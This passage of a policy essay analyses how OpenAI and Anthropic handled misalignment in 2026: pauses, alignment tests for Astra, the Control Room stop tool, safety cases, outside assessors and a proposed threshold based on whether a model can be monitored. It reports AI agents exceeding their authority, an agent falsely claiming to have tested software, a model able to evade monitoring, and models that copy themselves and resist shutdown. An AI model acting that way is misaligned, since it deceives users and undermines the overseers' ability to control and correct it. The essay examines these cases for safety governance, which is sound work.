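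The written promises were therefore a poor guide to what either company did. This matters for the remedy explanation, which rests on the assumption that developers avoided firm rules on misalignment because a rule might force a pause. Events forced pauses without such a rule. A company also has less reason to fear writing a strict rule if it can explain a partial slowdown as compliance or withdraw the commitment when it becomes too burdensome. But Anthropic had more reason to fear its old pledge than the pause, because the pledge could have stopped the training of a whole model for as long as the problem lasted, while the pause lasted several weeks and covered part of its training.

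Anthropic followed the pattern for misuse in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its strongest model for hacking. A company executive told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

### Better remedies and a firmer place for misalignment

If misalignment had a lesser place in the frameworks because remedies were lacking, developers should have given it more weight as remedies appeared. OpenAI did so in practice. After the break-in, it required a version of Astra to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it internally, restricted that use at first, and widened its monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could now test for misalignment, had its own threshold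 for acting on the results, and had ways to respond.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement, the three Tracked Categories in its framework. The assessment included misaligned behaviour only as part of the cyber threat, where it meant a model gaining substantial unauthorised access, evading security controls, or acting against another organisation's live systems without permission.

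An agent that falsely claimed to have tested a customer's software would not clearly fall under any of these, though this is close to the dishonesty Jain described. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably Critical in cybersecurity too, so its habit of exceeding its authority would have mattered under the framework. The framework had no separate binding threshold for dishonesty towards users, but OpenAI still gave the model's dishonesty as a reason for withholding it.

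#### Stopping a model

OpenAI also worked on stopping models faster. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which it described as a "new way to track and stop AI workloads". A tool like this should make future pauses smaller, because a company that can find and stop one task has less need to suspend every similar task while it investigates. It wouldn't help with problems that staff never noticed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. OpenAI's incidents are weak evidence on that question, because the agents do not seem to have been trying to survive a shutdown.

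#### Safety cases

In late September, OpenAI described how it would make a safety case before training a new model. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines cover alignment training and testing, checks on training tasks and their scoring, containment, and monitoring. Staff would write down their objections in advance, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would approve the run. OpenAI would also describe the remaining risk, keep the ability to pause or roll back the model, investigate incidents and publish what it learned.

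OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. They address a real gap, because the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had faulted the company for not saying how much assurance it needed. A safety case would at least put the evidence in one place where others could challenge it, but OpenAI's executives would still decide how much evidence is enough.

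Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today", but he doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He still worried that OpenAI was working through a list of known problems, and he wanted the board and some technical staff to have a veto as well. His most practical proposal was that OpenAI should count an incident as soon as a model tries to do something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems sensible, because a developer can learn as much about a model's tendencies from an attempt that a sandbox blocked as from one that succeeded.

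Others objected to the premise that training should continue while OpenAI improved its controls. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, understood OpenAI to be saying that its reinforcement learning must happen and that it would try to minimize incidents. He thought the company should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if this was hard to guarantee, that was the company's problem. Mowshowitz was less strict and could accept some expected damage if it was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but he thought potentially unlimited damage was very different.

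Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. Mowshowitz thought Uthmeier was conflating several complaints. Even so, developers may have to consider pauses sought by others as well as their own.

#### Outside assessors

Outside testers examined Astra before its release and could say more about misuse than about misalignment. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied whether Astra's reasoning would remain easy to monitor and warned that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time, could not complete its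 tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about whether Astra could be monitored overall.

A developer could show a safety committee the first two results as evidence that its misuse safeguards worked. The third result gave OpenAI a reason to worry, but it didn't provide a score that the company's safeguards had to reach. The same weakness in testing had made it hard to set a standard for misalignment in 2025, and it affected the outside experts as well as OpenAI.

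Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Mowshowitz. Common standards could reduce the problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge, since a company would lose less by pausing if its rivals had to meet the same conditions. That depends on whether the body can enforce its standards.

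### The promised rewrite of OpenAI's framework

The clearest test would be whether OpenAI made misalignment a separate risk category. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to develop the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations.

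OpenAI had not published a new version of its safety framework by 10 November, judging by the nine most recent posts on its *Safety* newsroom page. The posts, dated 7 October to 9 November, include an updated Model Spec, Control Room and a post on detecting misalignment. OpenAI therefore introduced several of the safeguards before it wrote the rules that would govern them.

The August announcement doesn't settle whether misalignment will become a separate category. OpenAI promised to organise its safeguards better, and it could do that while leaving misalignment inside cybersecurity. Version 2 already includes a way to create a separate category. OpenAI's listed response to autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists shutdown, was to make it a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI promised to decide on safeguards for internal and external use as its understanding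 matured.

OpenAI could also draw on the loss-of-control tiers in its document for regulators, although it said the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed to the industry a threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This would be closer to a threshold for misalignment than anything in version 2. Astra would be an awkward first case because OpenAI had found it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. The company would have to decide whether good behaviour in tests could make up for weaker oversight.
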